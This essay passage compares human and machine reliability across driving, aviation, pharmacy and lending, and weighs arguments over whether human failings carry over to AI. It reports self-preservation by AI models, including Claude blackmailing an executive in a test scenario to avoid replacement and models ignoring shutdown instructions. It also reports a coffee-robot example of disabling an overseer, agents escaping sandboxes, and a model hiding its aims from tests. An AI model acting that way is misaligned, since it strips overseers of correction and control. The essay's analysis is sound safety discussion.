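To measure how reliable drivers are, a researcher needs to know how many times they could have crashed but didn't. In *Are autonomous cars really safer than human drivers?*, the psychologist Peter Hancock points out that such non-events are hard to count, because people barely notice them or soon forget them. To estimate how many people they did not bump into in a corridor today, for example, someone would need to know how crowded it was and how long they spent there. Hancock writes that we can't say whether drivers have one collision per billion chances to crash or one per trillion. The number of chances is called *exposure*, and researchers usually have to substitute something they can count, such as miles.

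In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance (2022) made a rough estimate of how reliable American drivers are. They have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so if a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, there is one fatal crash for every 10 billion decisions. Vance compared this with an AI text generator that the safety organisation Redwood Research had made as reliable as it could. The generator succeeded about 99.997 percent of the time, or failed roughly once in 33,000 attempts. By this estimate, drivers were around 300,000 times more reliable.

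Vance argued that AI was advancing quickly at writing and making images while driverless cars seemed stuck in testing because the usual tests of AI measure average performance. A model that misreads one handwritten digit in a thousand counts as excellent, but a car that made a dangerous mistake that often would be useless. Driverless cars have since left the testing stage, and Waymo's taxis operate in 11 American cities, according to Jacobs in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study*. The distinction between average and worst-case performance still matters for any system that can do serious harm.

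The calculation is much weaker. Nobody has counted a driver's decisions, and it isn't clear what would count as one on an empty, straight road. At one decision per mile, the rate is one fatal failure in 100 million decisions, and at 1,000 per mile it is one in 100 billion. The invented number matters because Vance is comparing drivers with a text generator, whose failures are counted per piece of text. It would cancel out in a comparison of two drivers over the same miles.

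A commenter on Vance's essay raised the more serious objection that Vance counts a driver's decision as a failure only if somebody dies, but counts every bad output against the text generator. Drivers make many bad decisions and correct most of them a moment later. If one bad driving decision in a million is fatal, drivers would make a million bad decisions per 100 million miles, or one every 100 miles. At Vance's rate of 100 decisions per mile, that is one decision in 10,000, about three times worse than the text generator. The one in a million is as much a guess as the 100 decisions per mile, but it is enough to reverse Vance's result.

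Counting crashes instead of deaths also changes the answer, though less. American police recorded about 6.2 million crashes in 2024, according to Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint Real Hard*, and nearly 40,000 people die on the roads in a typical recent year. That is roughly 150 crashes per death, so Vance's figure falls to one crash in about 67 million decisions. IIHS estimates that drivers never report about half of all crashes to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. Including those crashes would halve the number of decisions per crash.

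Other commenters said that road and vehicle engineers deserve some of the credit for the low death rate. A crash barrier can keep a bad decision from becoming a death, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The death rate therefore reflects both drivers and a road system that engineers have spent a century adapting to drivers' weaknesses. One practical reply is that people should keep driving if machines are less reliable within that system, even if people are reliable only within it.

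### The estimate of 157,000 interventions

Flying offers better data than driving because trained observers sometimes ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record what the crew does. In 2016, Uber noted that pilot error was a leading cause of fatalities and said that full autonomy was the quickest way to the safest possible air taxi. Jon Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at NASA, used data from cockpit observations to answer claims like this in what he called a thought experiment, published in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019).

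| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Jet departures worldwide, 2007–2016 (Boeing) | 244 million |
| Accidents among them | 388 |
| Accidents involving human error, at 80 percent | 310 |
| Share of normal flights on which pilots handle a malfunction | 20 percent |
| Flights without an accident on which they did so | 48.8 million |

NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) repeats the claim that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every time human error contributes to an accident. The ratio comes from dividing 48.8 million by 310, which gives about 157,400.

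The 48.8 million flights include any on which the crew dealt with a malfunction, and many of those malfunctions might have done no harm if ignored. So the estimate doesn't show that pilots prevent 157,000 accidents for each one they help to cause. But if only one intervention in 1,000 prevented an accident, pilots would still have prevented 48,800 accidents and contributed to 310, a ratio of 157 to 1. The two totals would be equal only if one intervention in 157,400 had prevented an accident. Holbrook's conclusion that pilots do far more to make flights safe than to endanger them therefore holds even if the estimate is far too high.

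BALPA, the British pilots' union, argues that the number is too low because it covers only malfunctions, and not the other problems crews deal with, such as bad weather. The unions have an interest here. NASA's article appeared in an American pilots' union magazine beside an appeal to keep two pilots in every cockpit. The companies that blame pilots for most accidents also have an interest, since each pilot must be paid and takes up a seat that could be sold to a passenger.

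Holbrook and colleagues also looked for routine adjustments that don't appear in accident reports. In a survey of air traffic controllers in airport towers, 75 percent said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that their written procedures did not specify. An earlier study of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports found that only 12.4 percent kept fully to the published height and route for their arrival. Most of the flights departed from procedure and landed safely, although such a departure can look like a violation to someone investigating a crash. Some may have been avoiding a storm, but Holbrook and colleagues caution that the flight data don't reveal the reasons.

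### What automation leaves to people

When a machine takes over part of a job, the errors people make in the rest become harder to interpret. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why, mainly with examples from industrial plants. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operators must then do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, as well as watch the machine and take over when it fails.

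Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave several reasons why people are bad at taking over from machines. One is that physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. After watching a machine for long enough, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is wrong with the plant and the job needs more skill than usual.

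Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone taking over in an emergency has no time for that. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic controls also sometimes hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large for anyone to control.

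Automating routine cases affects the human record as well as the operators. Suppose a worker handles 990 routine cases and 10 hard ones each year, and gets one of each wrong. The error rate is 2 in 1,000. If a machine takes over the routine cases, the worker's error rate rises to 1 in 10, even though the worker is no worse than before. If lack of practice then causes one more mistake, the rate becomes 2 in 10. A manager who saw only these rates might decide to automate the hard cases too, because people seem to be bad at them.

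Some of the blame for such errors belongs to the design. The Air Current gives the example of the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 Max, whose designers counted on pilots to step in quickly and correctly if it failed. Designers also make errors. Bainbridge considered these a possible major source of trouble in automated plants, but the people who had collected figures on them were reluctant to publish them. Smith (2013) similarly writes in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* that automating cars moves some of the error from the driver to the designer.

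Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short time on every shift or, if that was not possible, practise on a simulator. The best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice from real failures.

### Whether a machine could make the same rescues

Holbrook's estimate compares pilots with an empty cockpit. If nobody had dealt with the malfunctions on those 48.8 million flights, some of the aircraft would probably have crashed, but their manufacturers had designed them for a crew. An aircraft designed to fly without one might deal with the same malfunctions itself. The Air Current, which is sceptical of the safety case for removing pilots, accepts that more robust automation could make many of their interventions unnecessary. Holbrook and colleagues don't rule this out either, and they study what pilots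 do well partly because engineers will need to know it to build machines that can do the same. Bainbridge thought that when a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, only an automatic response is fast enough.

People often rescue flights and often make errors, but neither fact is evidence for or against a machine. The rescues do raise the standard that a machine has to meet. Mike Sinnett of Boeing said in 2017 that carmakers had to do better than 40,000 road deaths a year, whereas an aircraft maker had "to be as good as zero".

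Introducing an autonomous system can also bring other changes that improve safety. In 2020 a helicopter pilot flying by sight near Los Angeles entered cloud, became disoriented and crashed, killing all nine people on board, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The Air Current argues that an autonomous aircraft would probably not have become disoriented, but that regulators would not have let it stray into cloud. It would have needed low-level routes for flying on instruments, which helicopters in the area lacked, and those routes would have made the human pilot safer too. Comparing an autonomous aircraft that has these routes with a human pilot who lacks them would attribute the safety the routes provide to the autonomous system.

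A fairer test would put crews and a machine through the same malfunctions in a simulator and count how many aircraft each saved. But as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. A machine might match the crews on every malfunction in the test and still fail on one its designers never imagined.

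## Whether human failings predict machine failings: the two opposed views

Human failings help predict a machine's failings only if the machine shares their causes, or has other causes with the same effect. People who expect human failings to carry over to machines name three ways this could happen. Machines learn from what people have written and approved. Nearly any goal gives a machine a reason to gain resources and keep people from stopping it. And competition can put machines in positions that have led people to cheat or fight. Opponents reply that the worst human failings come from biology, which machines don't have.

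### Learning from people

Companies train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing, then train it further by rewarding answers that their trainers approve of. Human writing includes lies and threats, so the model learns to produce those too. In a note quoted in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes that imitation may also help to explain why some models act to preserve themselves, because survival and control over one's circumstances are common themes in human writing. Trainers can also reward a behaviour without noticing. For example, if they tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model may learn to flatter.

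Futurism's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation* describes several experiments in which models resisted shutdown. Palisade Research, a safety group, found that some models ignored clear instructions to turn off. Anthropic found that its model Claude and others sometimes resorted to blackmail. In one scenario, Claude handled email at a fictional company and learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the plan.

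The philosopher Maarten Boudry calls this role-play in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*. He argues that the scenario contained so many hints towards blackmail that a program good at continuing stories would naturally produce it. Futurism likewise attributes the apparent survival drives mostly to patterns in the training data. These are good reasons not to conclude that Claude feared death, but they don't weaken the carry-over argument, which requires only that models imitate people. Blackmail would harm a real executive just as much if the model was playing a part. Boudry himself thinks that models' ability to imitate human deceit is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to people's email and bank accounts.

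Models can learn good conduct from people too. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, said in a December 2025 talk, speaking only for himself, that human writing gives models human concepts, such as goodness, that training can build on. Models may even pick up whole characters. When researchers trained a model to write bad code, it began to behave badly in other ways, as though it had inferred what sort of person would write such code. Training might bring out a virtuous character in the same way. Carlsmith also sees a danger in this. An AI's makers test it, retrain it and can shut it down. No human has been in that position, and a human-like character might react badly to it.

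Imitation is therefore a reason to look for particular human failings in language models, but not to expect them at human rates. It is no reason to expect them in a machine that learned nothing from people.

### The robot that fetches coffee

The argument from goals applies even to a machine that has never seen human writing. In *Instrumental Convergence* (If Anyone Builds It), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book on the dangers of AI, use driving as a comparison. Drivers have different destinations, but almost all of them have to stop for fuel. Similarly, continuing to run and gaining resources would help machines with very different goals. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*, because different ends converge on the same means, or instruments.

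The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a small example of the idea in a 2019 Facebook argument, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

Suppose a delivered coffee scores 1, a failure scores 0, and there is a 1 percent chance that the person will intervene. A robot that leaves the button alone has an expected score of 0.99, while one that presses it scores 1, so the best plan is to press. This is still true if the chance is one in a million, because the score doesn't penalize harming the person. Russell pointed out that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to reach this result.

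Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied that only very foolish engineers would build such a robot. Cars without brakes would kill people, he said, but carmakers fit brakes. In the example, engineers could deduct 0.05 for disabling a person, so pressing the button would score 0.95 and the robot would leave it alone. If the chance of intervention rose to 10 percent, leaving the button alone would score 0.90 and the robot would press it. But a deduction of more than 1 would work at any probability, because the robot can't gain more than 1 from the coffee, so LeCun is right that the remedy is simple for this one button.

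A real robot would have many other ways to prevent an interruption, such as locking the kitchen door or hiding its off-switch. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that engineers can't list every such exception, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to sell machines before they are safe. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who sided with LeCun, argued that killing people would be a bad plan for the robot because others might retaliate. He unintentionally gave an example of such an exception when he added that an all-powerful robot could just as well put a force field around its off-switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Fear of retaliation would also restrain the robot only while people could overpower it.

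Carlsmith suggests a different safeguard, in which a machine could refuse certain actions outright instead of weighing a penalty against the reward. An honest person refuses to lie in the same way, even when a lie would be useful. But a machine pursuing a distant goal may search for a plan that the refusals don't quite cover. Engineers would have to rule out enough of the similar plans as well, and Carlsmith isn't sure how hard that would be.

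LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. Boudry makes a similar point about chess programs, which don't resist when someone unplugs them just before checkmate. He recommends giving machines goals that apply only while they are running and that people can change at any time. That suits an errand or a game, but a system that runs a power grid never finishes its task, so it always has a reason to keep running.

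If these precautions failed, LeCun expected people to correct the objective, attack the machine physically or send a second machine built only to stop it. He thought the second machine would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialists beat generalists. Bengio, who was moderating, inferred from Russell's replies that this second machine might make matters worse, since it would carry weapons and its own objective might be wrong.

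### Whether there is time to correct a mistake

The two sides came closest to evidence when they discussed Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks, and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion, once it saw the side effects. He considered this ordinary maintenance. Russell thought it proved his point, because capable engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

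Both readings are fair, since Facebook's engineers made the mistake and then corrected it. The two sides disagree about whether people would have time to do the same with a more powerful machine. Bengio worried that as machines and organisations gain power, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to human survival.

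LeCun also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That is no longer true, but he remains unconcerned about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blames recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software. Leaks explain how the agents got out, but not why they did harm afterwards.

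### What the theorems prove

Russell's example concerns one imaginary robot, but many writers draw the much broader conclusion that capable machines will probably seek power over humanity. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these writers conflate several claims. Power might help an agent achieve many different goals even if most agents wouldn't pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that does pursue some power may not want enough to disempower humanity permanently, which the prediction of catastrophe requires. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor.

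Several researchers have tried to close these gaps with mathematics. Thorstad examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified case, an agent must end up shut down, in room A or in room B. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these states in six orders. Two put the highest reward on shutdown and four put it on one of the rooms, so an agent with randomly assigned rewards would avoid shutdown two times out of three. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for agents that make many moves. Under most rearrangements of the rewards, the better choice is the one that keeps more options open, and shutdown leaves no options.

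Thorstad accepts the theorem but objects that it concerns avoiding shutdown, and an agent can prefer staying on to being shut down without wanting to take over anything. "Power" in the theorem also means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and a machine that wants to save whales could use that power to save them.

He also shows how easily the result reverses. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, which is made up of ten harmless linked states. The agent does nothing there but count sheep, and it can never leave. Ten of the 12 states are now in Dreamland, so the highest reward falls there in ten cases out of 12. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay. If that is right, engineers have an easy way to make machines safe. But the reasoning may be wrong, perhaps because a sensible agent would see little difference between ten ways of counting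 sheep and one. In that case, we can learn little about what an agent will do by counting states.

Thorstad's last objection is that a machine gets its goals from training, not by random assignment, much as he got his values from his upbringing. He would rather help an old woman cross the street than rob her. If someone listed many other crimes he might commit against her, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but the longer list wouldn't make him any more dangerous.

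The objection depends on how well the training works. Thorstad is optimistic about the training, partly because he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer to a question shows only that a model can recognise a harmful plan. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that their worry is about machines that know what people want and don't care.

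Other philosophers have found a more limited version of instrumental convergence. Gallow shows in *Instrumental Divergence* that even an agent with random desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires it has. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by three philosophers including Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the second claim and argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

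Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends the idea that power is useful for most goals but finds that it is often of little help in predicting what an agent will do. If one option brings more money and another brings more allies, nobody can tell which gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The prediction becomes stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. The argument is therefore more informative about a machine with a ruler's powers than about one that does a clerk's job.

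### Competition

Competition might produce selfish machines even if no engineer set out to build one. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich examine a version of this argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Natural selection happens whenever individuals differ, some survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the differences. AI systems on a competitive market seem to meet these conditions, because they differ, companies drop the ones that do badly, and new versions build on old ones. Since natural selection tends to favour selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects it to favour selfish AI.

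Boudry and Friederich reply that the development of AI is more like the breeding of domestic animals. A breeder decides which animals reproduce and can choose the docile ones. Engineers have even more control, because they can redesign a system from scratch or borrow an idea from a competitor, whereas evolution in the wild proceeds mostly by small inherited changes. But they agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems were to "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, selection would favour those that resisted attempts to switch them off.

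Domestication is reassuring only if the breeders choose well, and people have also bred dogs to fight. Breeders can also select a bad trait by accident. Similarly, a debt-collection company that keeps whichever program recovers the most money may end up with one that bullies debtors.

Rivals can also come into conflict without being selfish by temperament. According to one theory of war, states fight partly because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Machines acting for those states would face the same difficulty, and making the machines docile would not remove the rivalry between their owners. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a very powerful AI would have a reason to stop people from building another, since the second AI might demand a share of the resources or destroy the first.

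### Causes that machines lack

Yudkowsky, now among the most pessimistic writers on AI, once argued that one human failing, corruption by power, would not carry over to machines. *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes this corruption as an evolved adaptation. On this account, some of our ancestors sincerely believed that they would rule better than the current chief, and their sincerity won them followers. Once in power, they found that they enjoyed it and used it to benefit themselves and their families, so they left more descendants, who inherited both the idealism and the taste for power. A revolutionary can therefore become a tyrant without having planned to.

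A machine has no such ancestors. Yudkowsky wrote that a Friendly AI, his term for a well-designed one with good goals, would no more become corrupt than its transistors would bleed. The evolutionary history is conjecture, and hunter-gatherer bands tend to be egalitarian, which would have given tyrants fewer opportunities. But if it is roughly right, the careers of human tyrants are weak evidence of how power would change a machine.

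In the same essay, Yudkowsky says he thinks people should follow rules such as "do not seize power, even for the good of the tribe", because their judgment is unreliable when they stand to gain. He doesn't think a society of AIs with accurate judgment would need such rules, and in some circumstances he would accept an AI's decision to kill one person to save five. A machine without this human weakness might therefore also lack the rules that guard against it, and people would have to rely on its goals and estimates being right.

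Favouritism may have an evolutionary origin as well. Boudry and Friederich note that natural selection can favour altruism towards relatives, and an official who gives a cousin a job is being altruistic in this way while harming the public. A machine has no relatives to favour, but if it learned from that official's past appointments, it might prefer the same families. Researchers have tested whether machines inherit bias in this way.

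In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues more generally that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In his view, people want to dominate rivals because they evolved by competing, so the desire is not part of intelligence itself.

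Zador and LeCun had made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the Scientific American article that started the Facebook debate, using other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that the desire to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) likewise treats stories about AI's will to survive as more revealing about people than about language models.

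Orangutans show that intelligence can exist without a desire to dominate. LeCun also used them to argue, against Russell, that goals adopted only as a means to something else drive behaviour much less strongly than built-in ones. He said this explains why solitary animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate. Orangutans are weaker evidence for this second claim, because an animal that lives alone may have little to gain from commanding others.

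It also doesn't follow that because evolution gave people this desire, a machine that did not evolve won't behave as if it had it. Drinking causes crashes, but a sober driver can still crash by falling asleep. The coffee robot has no testosterone and did not evolve, but it would still disable a person to improve its score. Yudkowsky can therefore consistently deny that a machine would inherit a desire for power and still expect it to seek power as a means to something else.

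Pinker replies that the scenario is self-refuting, because engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would not give it control without testing it, and a machine clever enough to take over would understand what people meant by a request for coffee. The first claim depends on how careful companies are when they compete, and on whether a machine that behaves well in tests will keep doing so afterwards. The second again assumes that a machine that understands an intention will act on it.

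### Whether to argue from people at all

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, thinks that most analogies about AI are weak evidence because people choose the ones that suit them. One popular analogy is raising a chimpanzee, which may be affectionate when young but maul its owner as an adult. Barnett asks why nobody chooses a golden retriever instead. Either animal can illustrate a possible outcome, but showing that the outcome is likely would require collecting all the relevant cases, including those that point the other way. The human record has the same problem, because whether people expect abuse from AI depends on whether they compare it with dictators or librarians.

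Critics of Barnett reply that nobody can observe future machines, so forecasters have to compare them with something. Yudkowsky and Soares propose to do without either comparison. In "Will AIs have human-like emotions?", from *If Anyone Builds It*, they recommend predicting a powerful AI the way one predicts a chess program, by asking which move would make it most likely to win. This works in chess because everyone knows what counts as winning. When an AI's goals are uncertain, the method leads back to the disagreement between Thorstad and Tarsney.

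*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that direct evidence about AI is now better than the analogies. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable starting point for predicting the next war. But it would be absurd to estimate the casualties in Ukraine that way, because there are reports from the war itself. Similarly, broad comparisons may have been the best evidence about AI in 2005, but researchers can now train a system and see how it behaves in unfamiliar situations.

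The essay mainly disputes the claim that AI will not share its makers' goals because people do not share evolution's "goal" of spreading their genes. Evolution selected genes, which shape a brain only indirectly, whereas training adjusts the AI itself. One reader replied that evolution only illustrates the more general point that success in training does not show how a system will behave elsewhere. That is true, but it is a reason to study the system, as the essay recommends.

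So far the direct evidence is mixed. Carlsmith complains that some pessimists count every strange thing a model does and ignore how often models behave well. At the time of his talk, he knew of no model that had reasoned that it should take over because its goals differed from those of humans. If machines have the alien motives Yudkowsky and Soares describe, he thinks such reasoning should have begun to appear as models became capable of it. He also admits that a machine that deliberately hid its aims would make the tests misleading, so researchers would have to rule out such deception in some other way before trusting them.

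Carlsmith doubts that a machine's safety depends much on how human it is. Image-recognition programs can make mistakes that no person would make, such as labelling a slightly altered picture of a gorilla as a school bus, yet they usually classify new pictures correctly. A machine could have equally strange motives and still do its job safely. Human motives also would not make it safe to give a machine unlimited power, since few people would trust another person with it.

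The table applies the comparison to five human failings. The last column gives another way a machine could fail similarly, whether or not it shares the human cause.

| Human failing | Main cause in people | Does a machine have this cause? | Another route to a similar failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | The body needs rest | Absent | A longer task gives more chances to make an error |
| Panic | Fear of death or injury | Absent | A language model may imitate frightened people |
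| Favouritism | Loyalty to relatives and friends | Absent | The machine may learn from decisions that favoured one group |
| Corruption by power | Possibly an evolved taste for power | Unknown: machines lack the ancestry, but human writing may pass on the behaviour | Power is useful for many goals |
| War | Rivals want the same thing and can't trust each other's promises | Present if machines act for such rivals | Buyers or armies may select aggressive machines |

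## How to compare the reliability of people and machines

A hospital or a bank can't predict how often a machine will fail just from knowing that it shares the cause of a human failing. Someone has to count the failures of both people and the machine, and the counts are comparable only if both had similar opportunities to fail. Researchers try to make the counts comparable by adjusting for differences in existing records, giving people and machines the same cases, or randomly dividing new cases between them.

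### Matching the exposure

Suppose a hospital pharmacy's dispensing machine and its team of pharmacists each fill 10,000 prescriptions a month. The hospital sends the machine mostly standard prescriptions and gives the pharmacists most of the complicated ones. If the machine makes 38 errors and the pharmacists make 82, the machine's error rate is less than half the pharmacists', but some or all of that difference may be due to the pharmacists' harder prescriptions.

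| | Standard prescriptions | Complicated prescriptions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 18 errors in 9,000 (2 per 1,000) | 20 errors in 1,000 (20 per 1,000) | 38 in 10,000 |
| Pharmacists | 2 errors in 2,000 (1 per 1,000) | 80 errors in 8,000 (10 per 1,000) | 82 in 10,000 |

The pharmacists make errors half as often as the machine on each kind of prescription. To compare them on the same workload, the hospital can apply the pharmacists' error rates to the prescriptions the machine handled. At those rates, the pharmacists would have made 9 errors on the 9,000 standard prescriptions and 10 on the 1,000 complicated ones, a total of 19 compared with the machine's 38.

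The adjustment covers only recorded differences. If doctors take their barely legible prescriptions to a pharmacist rather than a machine and nobody records this, the pharmacists will look worse than they are. Comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers can have the same weakness, because the companies choose where their cars drive.

The comparison also depends on the unit of exposure. A machine that makes half as many errors per prescription as a person but fills ten times as many prescriptions per hour makes five times as many errors per hour. If the number of prescriptions stays the same, errors per prescription is the better measure. If the machine's speed leads doctors to prescribe more, the hospital also needs to track the total number of errors.

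Both counts must also use the same definition of an error. The machine's log may include every wrong label, but a pharmacist who notices and replaces a wrong label may not record it.

### Giving both the same cases

If people and a machine work on the same cases, as in the studies that followed Meehl, neither gets easier cases. The machine's score can still mislead if it gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that classified photographs of skin cancers successfully, but partly by detecting a ruler, which appeared less often in photographs of harmless growths. A high score on those photographs is little help in predicting how well the system would do in a clinic that doesn't use rulers.

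Researchers also need to know the right answers. One common test of AI agents, τ-bench, simulates a customer service desk where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, including wrong answers in the key. Agents were significantly more accurate on these 26 tasks than on the full set. They also appeared to judge their own chances of success better, because the faulty key had made some agents seem overconfident when they were right.

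Some work has no answer key, so someone has to judge its quality. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human graders compare each AI agent's work with a paid professional's version and count how often it is at least as good. The best agent managed this on 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out, and on about 16 percent roughly eight months later. The center also tried using AI graders, which would be cheaper. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that they ranked the AI models correctly but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. On one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model had flaws that a grader could notice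 only by opening it.

The index can't measure how often human professionals fail, because the standard for each project is one professional's finished work, which passes by definition. To learn how reliable freelancers are, the center would have to give the same brief to a second freelancer and have the graders compare the two pieces of work.

### Randomised trials

Test cases are a sample of the work, and a good answer to one may not lead to a good result in practice. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign each new case to a person or the machine and compare what happens afterwards. Random assignment tends to make the two groups of cases similar, even in ways that nobody recorded, such as how many have bad handwriting.

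Comparing rates of rare harms requires very large trials. Suppose pharmacists seriously harm one patient in 1,000 and the machine harms one in 2,000. With 10,000 patients in each group, the trial should find about 10 harms by pharmacists and 5 by the machine. But if the two were equally safe, chance alone would split 15 harms at least that unevenly about 30 percent of the time. A trial of 20,000 patients could therefore easily fail to show that the machine is twice as safe.

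A sound result may also not apply elsewhere. *Weighting for External Validity*, by the economists Andrews and Oster (2017), explains that researchers can reweight a trial's results to match another population if the two populations differ only in ways the researchers have observed. This is the same adjustment as in the pharmacy example, and it fails for the same reason if the populations also differ in unobserved ways. For example, hospitals that volunteer for a trial may keep better records than those that buy the machine later, and a machine that depends on good records would do worse in the later hospitals.

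What a trial measures also depends on its design. If a pharmacist checks everything the machine does, the trial measures how well the two work together, not how well the machine would do alone. A trial in one hospital also can't show the correlated failures that could occur if every hospital used the same machine.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a trial is impractical, researchers often compare a machine with past human decisions, but those decisions affected which outcomes anyone could observe.

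Suppose a bank's loan officer sees 100 applicants and lends to 60, of whom 6 default. The bank wants to know whether a formula would have done better. The formula would also have accepted 60 applicants, including 50 whom the officer accepted. Of those 50, 3 defaulted. The officer refused the other 10, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The formula's total could be anything from 3 to 13 defaults, compared with the officer's 6, so the bank can't tell which would have done better.

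*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) examines this difficulty. The name comes from machine learning, where a recorded outcome is called a label. The problem also arises in bail decisions, because a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have returned to court.

The 10 refused applicants might not have behaved like accepted ones with similar application forms, because the officer met them and may have learned things the forms didn't ask about. If the bank assumes that they would have defaulted at the same rate as those accepted applicants, and that rate was one in ten, the formula's expected total is 4 defaults, fewer than the officer's 6. But if five of the ten told the officer that they were about to lose their jobs, and only those five would have defaulted, the formula's total would be 8.

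Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called *contraction*, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose the bank assigns applications to officers at random, and another officer lends to 90 applicants out of 100, of whom 15 default. The bank knows what happened to all 90, so it can use the formula to pick the 30 who looked riskiest and exclude them. If 11 of the 15 defaulters are among those 30, the remaining 60 loans include 4 defaults. The stricter officer had 6 defaults on the same number of loans to a similar group of applicants, so the formula did better.

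Contraction works only if officers receive similar applicants and differ in leniency. It also can't evaluate a formula that would accept more applicants than the most lenient officer did, because nobody knows what would have happened with the additional ones.

If every officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, reweighting can't help either, because the bank has no loans of that kind to reweight. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using the experts' agreement to fill such gaps. The bank can treat applicants whom officers consistently refuse as though they would have defaulted. This is sensible if the officers agree because they are right, but if they agree because they share a prejudice, the bank will count people as defaulters who might have repaid.

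A lender can test whether applicants it would normally refuse would repay their loans by approving a few of them at random and accepting the losses. A court would find it much harder to justify releasing defendants for such a test.

When researchers can't recover missing outcomes, they can still calculate the worst case. The US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before the Center for AI Safety had results for all 240 freelance projects. Fable 5 matched the professional on 16.1 percent of the 218 projects that the center could evaluate. According to The Decoder, its rate would have been 14.6 percent even if it had failed the other 22, which was still higher than any other model's.

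### What makes a human benchmark fair

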